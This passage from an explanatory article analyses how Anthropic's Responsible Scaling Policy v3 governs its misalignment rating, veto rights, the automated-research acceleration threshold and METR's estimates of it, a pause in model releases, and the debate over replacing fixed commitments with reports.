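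| Comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Anthropic delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |

The misalignment rating is therefore a reporting rating, although it is part of a policy that contains some gates. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what to develop or deploy. The board and the trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, learn of these decisions afterwards. They can veto a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with rivals. The trust can also ask for an outside review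 and must approve the choice of reviewers, but the reviewers can't block a release.

A worse rating might matter in one case. Anthropic must write an additional analysis if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust also gain their veto. The chief executive therefore has some reason to keep the rating below "high", or to justify the decision on other grounds. A move from "very low" to "low" is still far from that threshold.

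### Model 2

Anthropic announced in the August report that it had no plans to release Model 2. The link between this decision and the higher misalignment rating is doubtful. The same "low" rating covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, so the rating alone can't explain why Anthropic withheld Model 2. The policy also doesn't make "low" a reason to withhold a model.

Withholding Model 2 would also do little to reduce this risk, because Anthropic expects most of it to come from internal use, which the decision didn't stop. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes two more unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between August and October.

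### The research-acceleration threshold

A different measure came closer to affecting what Anthropic did. The policy has had a threshold for automated research since before version 3. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and another for a dramatic acceleration in progress. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if both of these hold:

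- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models
- it is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even faster progress

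"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one year. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in the same time. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate, because progress doesn't always rise in proportion to effort.

In August Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low". According to rud.is, Anthropic was less convinced of that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning the models did too well for the tests to measure further improvement. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November.

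METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about that figure.

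Staff estimates were much higher, with employees saying in informal polls in October that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The benchmark index may also exaggerate the real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. If the proper baseline were 20% faster, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

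People disagreed about what this meant for the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further. After reading her colleagues' report and the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

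Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had written in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

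Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The word "expect" in the threshold allows for this. It also makes the threshold a better early warning, since a company that had to wait for a confirmed doubling would act late. But it gives Anthropic a lot of discretion over when to say the threshold has been met. The confidence interval includes 2 and many values on either side of it, so for months the data could have supported a decision either way.

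Outsiders can't easily check the decision. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

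### After the threshold

Once a model meets the threshold, the policy requires outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. Anthropic also plans wider measures for this stage, including ambitious security research and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. This would improve monitoring coverage, one of the more useful inputs in its misalignment rating.

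The requirement to delay probably doesn't apply, because it depends on Anthropic having a clear lead. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that the main American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic puts its lead over the large Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dima adds that each new model would get six extra weeks of calibration before training on large datasets. This rule would last until January, when Anthropic would review it and could extend it. The company also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance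 and safeguards.

Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident at Anthropic had prompted the decision. It came 20 days after the filing, and faster progress is an obvious reason to want more time for safety work. But the policy does not specify a six-week delay, so the decision looks like a judgement that the policy allowed but did not require. For misalignment, the six weeks of extra work probably matter more than the pause in releases, because they could also make a model safer for Anthropic's own staff to use.

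### Reports without fixed gates

Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the October 2025 report, argued for replacing the old commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes Karnofsky as believing that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. One reason to agree is that a company has to write a fixed threshold before it knows what the evidence will look like. Anthropic's review of the old policy found that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and biology was especially unclear.

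Risk reports may also be more honest when they don't decide whether a model can launch, because nobody has to argue for a lower rating to get approval. In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating even though it thought its arguments probably supported the lower one, and it disclosed an embarrassing lapse in its classifiers. thezvi, often a critic, was grateful for how much Anthropic had voluntarily revealed. This is some evidence that a rating is easier to raise when little depends on it, though nobody knows what Anthropic would have written under the old rules.

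The old commitments did, however, help bring about stronger safeguards at Anthropic and frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A team that must finish a safeguard before launch has a strong claim on staff and money. Anthropic hopes its Roadmap will have a similar effect, but the Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic can revise them. In a follow-up post, thezvi concludes that nothing in version 3 is a commitment and that outsiders are left to trust the company.

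Breaking a promise does harm even when the promise was unwise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment people should hold the company to, unlike vaguer assurances about not pushing capabilities forward. thezvi argues that dropping the commitment will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's later promises. Anthropic wants an agreement to slow down together, which would depend on that trust.

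Legal enforcement may not fill the gap. Anthropic meets its obligations under laws such as California's through a separate compliance framework. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, objects that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing choices Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, including strict biological filtering and a delay to Mythos. These choices are evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but outsiders couldn't have predicted them from a published rating.

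Anthropic doesn't think reports are enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it writes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asks governments to do more. Its scaling policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. This would bring back a gate, but the gate would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic would no longer judge its own case.
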